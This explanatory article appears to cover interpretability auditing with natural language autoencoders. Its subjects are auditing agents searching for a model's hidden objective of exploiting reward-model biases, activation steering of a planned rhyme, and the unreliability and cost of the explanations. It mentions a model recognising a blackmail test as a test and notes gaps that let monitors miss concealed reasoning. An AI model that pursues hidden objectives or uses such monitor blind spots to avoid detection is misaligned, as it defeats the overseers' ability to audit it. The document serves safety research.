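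Choosing a layer where concepts are generally readable would not have prevented this. If Haiku 3.5 resembles Claude Sonnet 4.5, both depths fall within the middle band where the J-lens works well.

### Success rates of auditing agents

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help an auditor without prior knowledge of the answer. They used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original study. The agent could talk to the audited model and, depending on the test, use the autoencoder from just before the midpoint, a sparse autoencoder from the same layer, or a search of the training data.

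Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports. A report succeeded if it established that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, but listing quirks was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Claude's grades matched theirs, then kept the instructions fixed.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents without access to training data succeeded in 12–15% of audits when they had the natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's explanations across the reply and found one that described the behaviour as a known reward-model bias.

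Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. In an earlier Anthropic study, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it did not. A sparse autoencoder may therefore be partly a way to search its own training data, which is less useful if an auditor doesn't know what data caused the problem.

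So a sparse autoencoder at the right layer and a natural language autoencoder at the wrong layer both revealed the quirks but not their cause. Natural language autoencoders mainly helped agents connect a quirk to the objective, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks that agents found.

Agents that could search only the first-stage training text did well without any interpretability tool, because they soon searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents. Unexpectedly, agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse. They seemed to assume that misalignment comes from later training and spent most of their time on the second-stage data. The natural language autoencoder improved success rates for agents with data from both stages, but not for those with only the first-stage text.

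A success rate of 12–15% is low for a single audit, but an auditor can run several. If ten audits were independent, at least one would succeed about 72–80% of the time, compared with less than 26% without the tool. Someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones. Repeating the audit would not help much if every agent read a layer where the explanations never mention the objective.

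### Changing a planned rhyme

The layer may also have mattered in a second case from the same study, which involved changing what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku 3.5 for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing these features while strengthening one for "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined.

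In Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoder's explanation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited this explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then changed the model's own activation h in two ways:

steering: h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

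replacement: ‖h‖ × ĥ(edited)/‖ĥ(edited)‖

Steering keeps the original activation and pushes it towards the mouse version, with a strength α that the researchers choose. Replacement discards the original activation, including everything the explanation did not capture.

At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

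The layer is one plausible reason for the difference. In Othello-GPT, the board remained readable in layers where editing it no longer changed the predicted moves, and the rhyme plan in Opus 4.6 may be similar. But the two tests also used different models and autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan in Opus 4.6 may be spread over several tokens or the reconstruction too inaccurate.

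The strength of the change may also matter. Suppose the two reconstructions have a cosine similarity of 0.98, which is possible because most of the text is the same. Scaled to length 1, they differ by a vector of length √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.2. Steering at a strength of 0.5 pushes the activation two and a half times as far, which could explain why it partly worked where replacement failed. Repeating the replacement at several layers of Opus 4.6 would show how much the result depends on depth.

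The edited explanation contains the word "mouse", so steering might just have made that word more likely, without changing a plan. Another experiment avoided this problem by using an edit that did not name an answer. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steering with that edit made odd answers much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the team used the public version of the model.

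### False details in the explanations

The explanations often contain false details. One explanation of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, reports that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's statements were accurate 64% of the time for the theme of a text, 28% for people and other named things, and 24% for finer details. These figures cover statements about the input, which are easy to check. The accuracy of statements about the model's reasoning is unknown.

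Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the explanations for several neighbouring tokens. Deleting true statements also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual statements. They recommend reading the explanations for themes and checking those themes with another method. For example, the explanations for the English conversation that Opus 4.6 answered in Russian repeatedly mentioned a Russian user. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

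Variance explained is a poor guide to how accurate the explanations are. In the outside test, the researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's normal descriptions of the text and the other from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. A judge model then estimated how many of their statements were plausible.

| Starting descriptions | Variance explained | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements after |
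|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although nearly everything the second one wrote was implausible. This is partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the part of an explanation about the last token matters most for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained with only that part reached 0.67.

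Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model, and the Opus 4.6 autoencoder was far more accurate despite explaining less of the variance (0.61). Still, an auditor should not choose a layer by comparing the variance explained at different depths. A layer could score well because its activations are easy to reconstruct from the last word and the general topic, even if its explanations omit a hidden objective.

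Explanations can also miss things the model has written. In Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the scenario was probably a test. The researchers read explanations at 50 random tokens in each reply, and these showed test recognition less often than the replies themselves did. Even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the explanations showed no sign of it. Finding nothing suspicious at one layer and a few tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model is hiding nothing.

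### The cost of covering more layers

The obvious remedy is to read several layers, which takes little compute with probes but much more with autoencoders. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning for one autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or 24 processor-days. At that rate, covering every fourth layer of a 60-layer model of similar size would take 15 × 24 = 360 processor-days, not counting the preparation.

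Using the autoencoders also takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript generates 5 million tokens for one layer and 75 million for 15 layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens impractical to read in full, even at a single layer.

An auditor could reduce the work by training autoencoders at only three or four depths and reading only selected tokens. In the hidden-objective model, reward-model biases came up most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so that would be a good place to start. The autoencoders also seem to work on fine-tuned versions of the same model, although the team did not study this carefully. If they do, an auditor could reuse one set for many audits.

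Searching every layer may take less compute with individual neurons, since they need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned open models with the same neuron in the original model and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. The method requires access to the original model, and it's unclear whether it would reveal an objective that connects many behaviours.

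Anthropic now gives tools for reading activations a larger role in its safety work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey cautions that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. At least 85% of the audits of the hidden-objective model failed, even at a layer the researchers had chosen knowing the answer, which supports that caution.
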